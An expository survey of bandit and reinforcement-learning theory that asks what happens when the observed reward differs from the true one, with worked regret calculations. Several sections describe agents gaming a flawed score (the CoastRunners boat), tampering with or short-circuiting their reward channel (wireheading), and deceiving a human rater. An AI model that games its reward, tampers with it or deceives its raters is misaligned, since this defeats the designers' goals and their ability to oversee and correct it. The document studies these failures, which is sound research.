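# The assumption that the reward is given, and the theory of corrupted and misspecified reward

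## Bandits, Markov decision processes and regret

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act well by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The mathematical theory is about how fast the agent can learn. It nearly always takes the reward as given, meaning that it assumes the reward the agent receives is the correct measure of how well it acts. The simplest model in this theory is the multi-armed bandit.

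A bandit problem has K actions, called arms, and T rounds. In each round the learner picks one arm and sees the reward from that arm only, by convention a number between 0 and 1. The aim is to maximize the total reward over the T rounds. William R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind, where some patients receive the worse drug before anyone knows which drug is worse. The name dates from the 1950s, when, according to *Bandit Algorithms* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018), Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush were studying how mice learn which way to turn in a T-shaped maze. For their human subjects they commissioned a slot machine with two levers, which became a "two-armed bandit" because "one-armed bandit" was slang for an ordinary slot machine.

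Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the difficulty with a two-lever example. Five pulls of the left lever have paid 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10 dollars, five pulls of the right lever have paid 10, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and twenty pulls remain. The left lever averages 4 dollars against 2, but after only five pulls each, the right lever may just have been unlucky. Trying the right lever again loses money if it really is worse, but abandoning it loses more if it is better. This is the trade-off between exploration (trying an option to learn about it) and exploitation (choosing the option that looks best). A website faces the same trade-off when it chooses which headline to show each visitor and counts clicks as reward.

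### States, policies and discounting

In a bandit, the learner's choice does not affect the rewards the arms will give later, so the learner never has to plan. In a Markov decision process (MDP), actions can affect later rewards by changing the state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each state after a given action in a given state, and a reward function, which assigns a number to each such step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A bandit is an MDP with only one state. If a doctor treats one patient for a year, for example, the state is the patient's condition this month and the action is the choice of drug. A harsh drug may relieve the symptoms now but leave the patient weaker next month.

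A policy is a rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives three steps from now is worth 2 × 0.9³, or about 1.46, which is more than a reward of 1 now. With γ = 0.7, it is worth about 0.69, which is less. Discounting also keeps the total finite when the process has no end. For example, a reward of 1 on every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

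### Regret

A raw total of rewards is a poor measure of a learner, because some problems simply pay better than others. The field therefore compares the total with what the best arm would have earned. Write x_t(a) for the reward that arm a offers in round t, and a_t for the arm that the learner pulls. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over a of Σ x_t(a) − Σ x_t(a_t).

The standard aim is sublinear regret, meaning regret that grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round tends to zero.

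How low the regret can go depends on where the rewards come from. In a stochastic bandit each arm has a fixed probability distribution, unknown to the learner, and every pull is an independent draw from it. Let μ(a) be the mean of arm a, μ* the highest of these means, and Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a) the gap of arm a. Here it makes more sense to compare the learner with the arm that is best on average than with the arm that happened to come out ahead, and the usual measure is the pseudo-regret, which takes the expectation before the maximum:

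max over a of E[Σ x_t(a) − Σ x_t(a_t)] = T μ* − E[Σ μ(a_t)] = Σ Δ(a) · E[n(a)],

where n(a) is the number of times the learner pulls arm a and the last sum runs over the arms. So the pseudo-regret is just a bill: each pull of a worse arm costs that arm's gap.

Suppose two arms each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. Neither arm is better, so the pseudo-regret is zero whatever the learner does. Yet over 100,000 rounds one arm will pull ahead by luck, and the expected regret against that arm is about 89. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) point out in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* that such fluctuations, of order √T, generally rule out any better bound on the expected regret, whereas the pseudo-regret can grow as slowly as log T. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) warn in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* that pseudo-regret,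 the weaker measure, can be small even when some runs have large regret, because negative regret in other runs offsets it. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, calls T μ* − Σ μ(a_t) "regret" and notes that others call it pseudo-regret.

Regret extends to MDPs, with the best policy in place of the best arm. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, defines it as the expected return of an optimal policy minus that of the learner's policy. For undiscounted processes that continue indefinitely, the common definition is T g* − Σ R_t, where g* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can reach. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) replaces this with a pseudo-regret, for the same reason as in bandits, to remove noise the learner cannot control.

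### When the rewards follow no pattern

In an adversarial bandit, rewards need not come from fixed distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe it as a rigged casino, whose owner sets the payoff of every machine in every round to any value between 0 and 1. No gambler could match the best sequence of pulls, so the goal is to do nearly as well as the best single machine played in every round. If the owner reacts to the gambler's choices, even that comparison is harder to interpret, because a gambler who had stuck to one machine would have faced different payoffs.

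A learner that chooses by a deterministic rule fails here. With two machines, the owner can work out which one the learner will pull next, make it pay 0 and make the other pay 1. After T rounds the learner has collected nothing, while the two machines have offered T in total. One of them has therefore offered at least T/2, so the learner's regret grows linearly with T. To avoid this, the learner has to choose at random, so that the owner cannot know the next pull.

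EXP3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation", does this. It comes from *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002), which makes no statistical assumptions about the arms. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each arm's total loss, where loss means 1 minus the reward. In each round it draws an arm from its current probabilities, divides the loss it receives by the probability of having drawn that arm, and adds the result to the arm's total. An arm with probability 0.1 and a loss of 1 adds 10 to its total in about one round out of ten, so the estimate is right on average even for arms the learner rarely pulls. The new probabilities are proportional to exp(−η × estimated total loss), where η is a small step size. For a suitable η, the pseudo-regret is at most √(2TK ln K). No algorithm can guarantee better than order √(TK).

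### Active arm elimination

Fixed distributions allow much lower regret over long runs. The best-known algorithm for them is UCB, for "upper confidence bound", which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) analysed in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. UCB adds a margin for uncertainty to each arm's average reward and pulls the arm with the highest sum. The margin shrinks as an arm is pulled more often, so UCB chooses an arm either because its average reward is high or because it has rarely been tried.

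Active arm elimination uses the same margins but is easier to analyse. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) developed the approach in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Slivkins teaches the following version.

1. Pull every arm that is still in play once.
2. For each of these arms, compute the average reward so far, m(a), and the radius w(a) = √(2 ln T / n(a)), where n(a) now counts the pulls so far. The confidence interval runs from m(a) − w(a) to m(a) + w(a).
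3. Drop any arm whose whole interval lies below the interval of some other arm.
4. Go back to step 1. Once a single arm is left, pull it until the rounds run out.

The radius contains T, so the learner has to know the number of rounds in advance. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) treats this as a mild restriction, since the standard doubling trick removes this requirement.

The regret bound has a short proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws between 0 and 1, implies that the average of n pulls differs from the arm's mean by more than w with probability at most 2/T⁴. There are K arms and at most T values of n, so if K is below T, the probability that any interval ever fails to contain its arm's mean is at most 2/T². Regret cannot exceed T, so such failures add at most 2/T to the expected total, which is negligible.

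Suppose, then, that every interval contains its mean. The best arm always survives, because the top of its interval is at least μ* and no other interval can start above μ*. Now take a worse arm with gap Δ. While it stays in play, it and the best arm have had the same number of pulls, n, and their intervals overlap, so the worse arm's average plus w is at least the best arm's average minus w. Each average lies within w of its own mean. Putting these together gives

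Δ ≤ 4w = 4√(2 ln T / n), and hence n ≤ 32 ln T / Δ².

Each of those pulls adds Δ to the regret, so the arm contributes at most about 32 ln T / Δ, which is of order log(T)/Δ. A smaller gap reduces the regret per pull but makes the arms harder to tell apart. The second effect is stronger because the number of pulls grows as 1/Δ², while the regret per pull shrinks only in proportion to Δ.

The bound goes to infinity as Δ goes to zero, but the actual regret does not, because an arm with gap Δ adds at most ΔT. Slivkins combines these two bounds to get one of order √(KT log T) that holds for any set of gaps. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically in T for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every stochastic bandit. Their lower bound has the same log(T)/Δ form as UCB's upper bound.

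### Two machines and 100,000 pulls

Suppose that machine A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, that machine B pays 1 with probability 0.4, and that T is 100,000. The gap is 0.2 and ln T is about 11.51. If the averages sit close to their means, the intervals develop like this:

| Pulls of each machine | Radius w | Interval for A | Interval for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.480 | 0.12 to 1.08 | −0.08 to 0.88 |
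| 1,000 | 0.152 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| 2,303 | 0.100 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

After about 2,303 pulls of each machine, the intervals stop overlapping and the algorithm drops B. Chance will shift that moment by a few hundred pulls either way. Each pull of B adds 0.2 to the regret, for a total of about 461, and the remaining 95,000 or so rounds add nothing. A learner that alternated between the machines to the end would have a regret of 10,000. The proof guarantees only that the algorithm pulls B at most about 9,210 times, for a regret of 1,842. This bound is higher than the regret of a typical run because it covers the case where both averages err as far as their intervals permit.

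Halving the gap to 0.1 quadruples the pulls needed to separate the machines, to about 9,210 of each, and doubles the regret bound to 921. If the gap stays at 0.2 but play lasts a million rounds, the bound rises only from 461 to about 553.

The constants in the guarantee for elimination could be much smaller. For these two machines the Lai–Robbins limit is about 2.5 ln T, or 28 at this horizon, though it strictly applies only as T goes to infinity. The guarantee for elimination is 1,842, well above the 527 for EXP3, even though EXP3's guarantee doesn't require fixed distributions. Elimination's guarantee grows only logarithmically, so it becomes the smaller of the two at longer horizons. At a hundred million rounds it is about 2,950, compared with about 16,650 for EXP3.

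This calculation uses only the reward that the learner observed, with no separate true reward. The learner averages the payments it received and compares only those averages when deciding whether to drop machine B. It never observes μ or Δ, but both are defined from the means of the distributions that produced those payments, and the regret is a sum of gaps like Δ.

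## What it means to take the reward as given

Bandit theory usually uses one symbol for the reward, but questioning whether that reward is right requires a second symbol. Let r* be the true reward, which is what the designer or user wants maximized, whether or not anyone can observe it. Let r̂ be the observed reward, the number that the learner receives. The reward channel is the set of sensors, code, raters and graders that turn events in the world into r̂.

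Taking the reward as given then amounts to four claims, and each can fail while the others hold.

| The reward is | Meaning | Where the formalism contains it |
|---|---|---|
| correct | r̂ = r*, at least on average | One symbol serves for both the learner's data and the regret |
| exogenous | The learner's actions cannot change how situations are scored | The reward function is a fixed part of the MDP |
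| visible | The learner sees a reward after every action | The order of play: act, then observe |
| scalar | A single number, summed over time, can express the goal | The return is a sum of real numbers |

In the textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári, the learner chooses an action and the environment "then reveals a reward". Regret is the difference between totals of that same reward. Their short list of the framework's limits includes the visibility of the reward, the absence of planning and the absence of strategic opponents, but not the correctness of the reward. They do remark a little later that "the real objective is rarely just to maximise clicks". For MDPs, the survey *Reinforcement Learning* leaves the reward function for the user to define. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) explicitly states, in order to question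 it, the assumption that the designer can assign rewards to states so that an agent that maximizes them completes the task.

### Correctness: a boat race and two adverts

Most people take the aim of the video game CoastRunners to be finishing a boat race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but does not directly reward progress round the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play for those points. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

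The reward channel worked correctly here. The game computed the score by its own rules, and the agent received it intact. But the score was only a proxy reward, a function used in place of the true one, and in the lagoon a high score did not mean a high true reward. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race.

DeepMind (2020) treats the case as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to make a goal easier to learn. Such bonuses are harmless if they are "potential-based", meaning the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. Over a long run these terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, so the bonuses favor no route over another. The targets, however, gave points again on every lap. But by OpenAI's account, the points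 came from the targets to begin with, so there was hardly any reward for finishing that bonuses could distort.

A bandit with two adverts shows what an incorrect reward does to a regret bound. Visitors click on advert A with probability 0.10 and on advert B with probability 0.08. They buy something with probability 0.02 after seeing A and 0.05 after seeing B. The company wants purchases, but the learner receives clicks as its reward. A is better by 0.02 in clicks, while B is better by 0.03 in purchases.

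Suppose the learner uses active arm elimination and the averages are close to their means. Once the learner has shown each advert 20,000 ln T times, both radii have shrunk to 0.01, so it drops B and shows A to everyone from then on.

| Rounds T | Showings of B | Click regret | Purchase regret | Purchase regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 276,310 | 5,526 | 21,711 | 0.022 |
| 10 million | 322,362 | 6,447 | 290,329 | 0.029 |
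| 100 million | 368,414 | 7,368 | 2,988,948 | 0.030 |

The click regret grows logarithmically, in line with the theory, but the purchase regret approaches 0.03 per round and stays there. The company would do better by tossing a coin for each visitor, which would lose only 0.015 purchases per round. If the same algorithm received purchases as its reward, it would lose about 4,300 purchases over ten million rounds.

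A bandit problem can use either purchases or clicks as its reward. Lattimore and Szepesvári use purchases when they discuss where to place a "buy it now" button, and clicks when they discuss adverts.

### Exogeneity: where the reward comes from

By convention, anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, even if it is inside the same machine. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore part of the environment, and so is the circuit that computes its reward. The reward is placed there because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it. This convention only determines how the problem is modeled and does not prevent a physical robot from tampering with its reward circuit.

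Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observe that the theory is "completely insensitive to the source of rewards", apart from requiring that they be bounded. They consider this a strength because it makes the theory general, and a weakness because it puts off the question in their title. The usual diagram shows a "critic" in the outside world that gives the agent rewards. Following Sutton and Barto's textbook, they write that this picture is seriously misleading for animals, whose reward signals always arise inside them, for example in the dopamine system. They therefore divide the environment into external and internal parts and place the critic in the internal one.

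They propose that evolution selects the reward function in animals. They define an optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, and they searched for one by simulation. An agent lived for 75,000 steps on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Of the 3,240 reward functions they tried, every one that beat the best function based on fitness alone penalized thirst. So a reward that deliberately differs from the true goal can serve that goal better when the learner has limited time. A designer may therefore have reason to make r̂ differ from r*, even though equating them is convenient for theory.

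Exogeneity fails when the agent can interfere with the critic. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. A more capable agent might take over the reward channel on purpose, a behavior known as wireheading.

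The 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives a causal account of such tampering. The reward function has parameters θ, with θ* for the intended values and θ_t for those in force at time t:

r*_t = R(s_t; θ*) and r̂_t = R(s_t; θ_t).

The next parameters, θ_{t+1}, depend on the current ones, the intended ones, the state and the agent's action. In an ordinary MDP, θ never changes.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's tile, the reward parameters change to their intended values, +1 per diamond and −1 per rock. Two other tiles switch the parameters between −1 and +1 whenever the agent steps on them. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks as well as diamonds.

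Everitt and colleagues draw this as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. An action can raise the observed reward through the state, as the user hopes, or through θ. Tampering can be a means to reward only if a path leads from an action through θ to a reward, so a design without such a path rules this out. An arrow means only that an influence is possible, so the presence of such a path does not show that the agent will tamper.

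A standard MDP cannot express what is wrong with this behaviour. If the tiles are ordinary parts of the state, the agent has found the best policy. It counts as tampering only because someone has designated those tiles as the reward function and expects the agent to leave them alone.

One remedy is to have the agent judge all future states by its current reward function, so that at time k it maximizes the sum of R(s_t; θ_k) instead of R(s_t; θ_t). Switching a tile then gains it nothing under that function. If the agent foresees that new parameters would change its later actions, it protects its current ones, avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Both results need further conditions, such as that the parameters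 affect the world only through the agent.

The agent that gathers rocks has protected its reward function from interference, but the function is still wrong. The boat exploited a flawed scoring rule that never changed, which is the reverse of tampering with a sound one. Everitt and colleagues call the boat's behavior gaming and exclude it from their definition of tampering.

### Visibility: rewards that the learner does not see

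Partial monitoring is the branch of bandit theory in which the learner does not necessarily see its loss. Two matrices define a game, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The loss matrix gives the loss for each combination, and the feedback matrix gives what the learner sees. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019) write in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* that the framework "decouples the loss and the observations". In an ordinary bandit, the two matrices are identical.

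*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that answers questions with either a weak, cheap language model or a strong, expensive one.

| Action | Loss if the weak answer is right | Loss if it is wrong | What the learner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the weak answer | 0 | ℓ, greater than 1 | Nothing about its correctness |
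| Query the strong model | 1 | 1 | Whether the two answers agree |

If ℓ is 5, the service should query the strong model whenever the weak one has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong. But it can only learn those chances by paying for queries.

Every finite game of this kind falls into one of four classes, in which the lowest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over T rounds is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. The class depends on whether the learner can work out differences in loss between actions from the feedback. Consider a spam filter that can deliver a message, file it as spam, or ask the recipient. A mistake adds a loss of 1, asking adds a loss of c, and only asking reveals whether the message is spam. If c is below 1/2, asking is the best action when the filter is unsure enough, and the regret grows as √T. If c is above 1/2, asking is never the best action,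 so gathering information always adds regret, which grows as T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 instead of 1,000. Without the option to ask, the regret grows linearly.

The two adverts belong in that last class if purchases determine the loss and clicks are the feedback. No function of the clicks gives the difference in purchases, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. A designer can therefore use the theory to detect the problem before the first round, but only if the loss matrix includes purchases.

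Partial monitoring still assumes that the reward is correct. In *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011), the learner does not observe its loss in each round, but it knows the loss matrix, which determines its score. In the routing example, Balagopalan and colleagues assume that the strong model is correct. If the strong model is wrong, the loss matrix is wrong too, and the regret bound applies to agreement with the strong model, not to the quality of the answers.

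In dueling bandits, the reward is hidden in another way, since the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) fits this into the same framework. Each arm has a numerical utility that the learner never sees, and regret is measured in those utilities.

The corresponding model with states is the monitored MDP. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) write in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* that "a tenet of reinforcement learning is that the agent always observes rewards". In their model, a second process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees the reward. The monitor might be a human supervisor who sometimes leaves the room. The task stays the same while the supervisor is away, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. *Generalization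 in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) points out that an ordinary MDP is the case in which the monitor always shows the reward. The better-known partially observable MDP hides the state instead.

*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives an example in which a button turns monitoring on. While monitoring is on, the agent sees its rewards but incurs a penalty. The best policy is to leave monitoring off and walk to the cell with the reward, which the agent collects without seeing it. But the agent must first press the button to find that out.

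When a reward can never be observed, Kazemipour and colleagues have the agent assume it has the lowest possible value. For example, suppose the agent can choose between gold bars and a door that hides either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. If it can never observe which is behind the door, it takes the gold. They also assume that the monitor is truthful, so in this model r̂ is either the true reward or missing. Without that assumption, the monitor could return arbitrary numbers, such as zero every time.

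### Scalar reward: one number for every goal

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues work out the requirements that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold, without affirming or refuting it. They state these requirements as conditions on preferences between outcomes, including that the preferences rank any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this last condition excludes goals that involve incomparable outcomes or values with no common measure.

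Some clear goals can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, an agent might pass two crossings and have to turn the same way at both, with left-left and right-right equally good. If both routes earn the highest possible total, left and right must each earn the maximum at each crossing, so left-right earns the highest total too. A reward can express this goal if the state at the second crossing records the first turn. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some combinations of task and environment have no suitable reward function. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether one exists and, if so, construct it.

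Another dispute is about goals with several parts. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in 2021 that reward is enough to account for intelligence, and that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) replies by defending methods that keep the objectives separate. In the advert example, suppose that the company values both clicks and purchases, and counts each purchase as w clicks. Advert A is then worth 0.10 + 0.02w and B is worth 0.08 + 0.05w, so B is better only if w is above 2/3. If the designer guesses 0.5, the learner will settle on A and have low regret by that measure, even if the right w is above 2/3. The weighted sum can express the company's goal, but somebody must still find the right w, and the learner's data contain no information about it.

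### Noise, hostile rewards and wrong models

Three familiar topics in bandit theory take the reward as given, even though they can look like doubts about it. The mildest is zero-mean noise. A machine that pays 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise never pays 0.6, but its average payment converges to 0.6. If r̂ equals r* plus an error that averages zero for every action, more data bring the learner closer to the truth. In their 2017 paper, Everitt and colleagues stress that a corrupted reward is a harder problem because its errors need not average out. More laps of the lagoon give the learner more evidence that circling it earns a high reward, but they don't correct the error in that reward.

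In an adversarial bandit, an opponent picks the rewards, but they are still the real payoffs, and regret is measured in them. EXP3's guarantee therefore applies to clicks and not to purchases. Over ten million rounds, it limits the click regret to about 5,266. Each showing of B adds 0.02 to that regret, so on average EXP3 shows B at most about 263,000 times and loses at least 292,000 purchases compared with always showing B. A tighter bound on click regret would raise that minimum loss.

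The terminology is most confusing with "misspecified" bandits. A linear bandit describes each arm by a list of d features and assumes that the arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of them. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studies the case where the actual means deviate from any such sum. This is function-class misspecification, which means that the learner's model cannot represent the reward exactly. The reward itself is still correct, and regret is still computed from the actual means.

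It too can cause linear regret. Suppose that some linear function comes within ε of the true mean of every arm. For k arms and n rounds, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) proves a bound of the form

regret ≤ C [√(d n log(nk)) + ε n √d log n],

where C is a constant. The second term grows at least in proportion to n for any fixed ε above zero. However, the bound is a worst case, and a bad model does not always lead to bad choices. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) derives conditions under which standard algorithms keep sublinear regret even though the model is badly wrong. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) gets a similar result by allowing larger errors for arms that are further from the best.

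The learner can also drop the linear model and average each arm's rewards separately. This may be slow when there are many arms, but the averages converge to the right values because the reward data are right. Changing the model doesn't help in the advert example, because even a perfect model of clicks gives the learner no information about purchases.

### Corruption and misspecification

A corrupted reward differs from the true one because something in the channel altered it. A misspecified reward reaches the learner unaltered but does not express what the designer wants. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues modelled the boat race, the shower and wireheading in the same way, with a true reward function r* and a corruption function that turns it, state by state, into the observed reward function r̂. They note that one could equally specify the two reward functions and leave the corruption function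 implicit. The two faults are therefore formally the same, since in both r̂ differs from r* in some states and regret is calculated from r*. A learner that sees only r̂ gets the same data in either case.

Corrupted and misspecified rewards need different remedies. When a reward is corrupted, a correct one exists but the channel has spoiled it, so an engineer can waterproof the sensor, fix the bug or take a second reading. A better definition of cleanliness would not fix a sensor that shorts out in the shower. Repairing the channel would not have helped with the boat, because nobody had written down the right score, and the designers had to go back to what they wanted. OpenAI suggested having the agent learn from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the course, or having people judge the agent's runs. Another idea was to train on many similar games so that the agent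 would infer that finishing matters, though it might also infer from games with a small penalty for leaving the road that leaving the road is never serious.

Corrupted reward is harder to distinguish from misspecified reward when human raters supply it. Suppose an agent gets high marks for a confident answer that is false. If the rater wanted a true answer and the agent deceived them, the channel corrupted the reward. If the instructions told the rater to mark for confidence, the reward was misspecified. The marks are identical, but telling the rater that the answer is false and asking for a new mark would separate the cases. A deceived rater would lower the mark, while a rater following the instructions would not change it.

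## Random errors in the reward

An observed reward can be wrong purely by chance. If the errors average zero for every arm, they only slow the learner down. Suppose that r̂ = r* + ξ, where ξ is drawn afresh each round from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance s². The radius in active arm elimination then has to widen from √(2 ln T / n) to √(2(1 + 4s²) ln T / n), and the learner needs 1 + 4s² times as many pulls to separate two arms, but its regret still grows only as log T. For machines A and B, which pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4, a typical run of 100,000 rounds with s = 0.5 pulls each machine about 4,605 times before dropping B, instead of 2,303, and the regret rises from 461 to 921.

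When a reward can only be 0 or 1, a wrong report is always too low if the true reward is 1 and too high if it is 0. The average error therefore depends on the true reward, and collecting more data will not remove it.

### Confusion matrices and corrected rewards

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe such errors with a confusion matrix C. If the reward can take M values, the entry in row j and column k is the probability that the learner sees the k-th value when the true reward is the j-th. In their main model, these probabilities are the same in every state and for every action.

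With binary rewards the matrix needs only two numbers. Let e₊ be the chance that the channel reports a 1 as 0, and e₋ the chance that it reports a 0 as 1. For an arm with true mean μ, a reported 1 is either a true 1 that came through or a true 0 that flipped, so the observed mean is

(1 − e₊)μ + e₋(1 − μ) = (1 − e₊ − e₋)μ + e₋.

The errors add e₋ to every arm's mean and shrink every gap by the factor 1 − e₊ − e₋.

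A learner that knows the two rates can undo this. It replaces each reported 1 with a number c₁ and each reported 0 with a number c₀, chosen so that the average comes out right whatever the true reward was:

(1 − e₊)c₁ + e₊c₀ = 1 and e₋c₁ + (1 − e₋)c₀ = 0.

The solution is

c₁ = (1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) and c₀ = −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋).

If e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1, the observed mean is 0.7μ + 0.1. This gives 0.52 for machine A and 0.38 for machine B, so the gap between them is 0.14 instead of 0.2. The corrected rewards are c₁ ≈ 1.29 and c₀ ≈ −0.14. After a true 1, the learner receives c₁ with probability 0.8 and c₀ otherwise, which averages 1. After a true 0, the corrected reward averages 0.

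The correction removes the bias but increases the variance. For machine A, the variance of a single payment rises from 0.24 to about 0.51. The learner needs 1/0.7² ≈ 2.04 times as many samples, so elimination pulls each machine about 4,699 times before it drops B, and the regret in true reward is about 940.

The same factor appears in MDPs. For more than two reward values, Wang and colleagues obtain the corrected rewards by multiplying the list of true values by the inverse of C. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges to the optimal policy with these rewards. For a version of Q-learning that works in phases, their upper bound on the number of samples grows by the factor 1/det(C)². For binary rewards, det(C) is 1 − e₊ − e₋, so the factor is 4 if the two rates add up to 0.5 and 100 if they add up to 0.9. If they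 add up to exactly 1, the reports carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Above 1, the reports reverse the ranking of the arms, but a learner that knows the rates can still correct them.

### When errors change the best choice

If e₊ + e₋ is below 1 and the rates are the same for every arm, a bandit learner doesn't need the correction. The observed means are in the same order as the true ones, so the learner still finds the best arm without using e₊ or e₋, though it takes longer.

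This fails if the error rates depend on the action. Suppose machine A has e₊ = 0.4 and e₋ = 0.1, while machine B has e₊ = 0 and e₋ = 0.2. Each pair sums to well under 1. The observed means are 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.40 for A and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 for B. Elimination drops A after about 6,400 pulls of each machine and then plays only B. Over 100,000 rounds, its regret in true reward is about 18,700, compared with 10,000 for a learner that alternates between the machines. Correcting each machine's observed mean with its own error rates recovers the true means of 0.6 and 0.4.

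With three or more reward values, errors can reverse the order of the arms' average rewards even when all arms share the same confusion matrix. Suppose one arm always pays 0.5 and another pays 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. If the channel reports 0.5 as 0 in 40 percent of cases and makes no other mistakes, the first arm appears to pay 0.3 on average and the second 0.4.

In an MDP, the added e₋ can also matter, because the agent collects it on every step. Suppose an agent can either finish a task, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or idle forever with a reward of 0 on each step. With e₊ = 0.2, e₋ = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the observed value is 0.8 for finishing and 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 for idling, so the agent idles. With the corrected rewards, the value is 1 for finishing and 0 for idling.

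### Experiments with unknown error rates

In practice the learner does not know the confusion matrix, so Wang and colleagues estimate it by majority vote. For each pair of state and action, the agent takes the most frequent report as the true reward and counts how often the other reports disagree with it. This requires the true reward of each pair to be deterministic. If a machine is reported to pay 1 on 52 percent of pulls, it might be a correctly reported machine with a mean of 0.52 or machine A behind a faulty channel, and voting cannot distinguish the two.

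They tested the method on CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps and earns +1 per step. The noise turned some of these rewards into −1. At a noise rate of 0.3, Q-learning scored 134.9 on the raw rewards, 149.3 with a known matrix and 161.1 with an estimated one. At 0.1, the known matrix brought no gain (165.8, against 170.0 on raw rewards). It helped much more at 0.7, where DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, scored 17.2 on raw rewards and 185.8 with a known matrix. When 70 percent of the +1s are turned into −1, a step is worth −0.4 on average, so the agent maximizes observed reward by dropping the pole as soon as possible.

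With PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, the estimated correction raised the average score on five Atari games by 84.6 percent at a noise rate of 0.1 and by 80.8 percent at 0.3. But it lowered some scores, including the one for Seaquest at a noise rate of 0.3, which fell from 408.7 to 262.4.

A finite matrix is awkward to apply to continuous rewards, such as a robot's speed. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) divides the range of rewards into intervals and uses the confusion matrix to give the probability that a reward moves from one interval to another. A reward that moves keeps its position within the interval. With rewards from 0 to 10 and five equal intervals, if a true reward of 3.4 moves from the second interval to the fifth, the agent receives 9.4.

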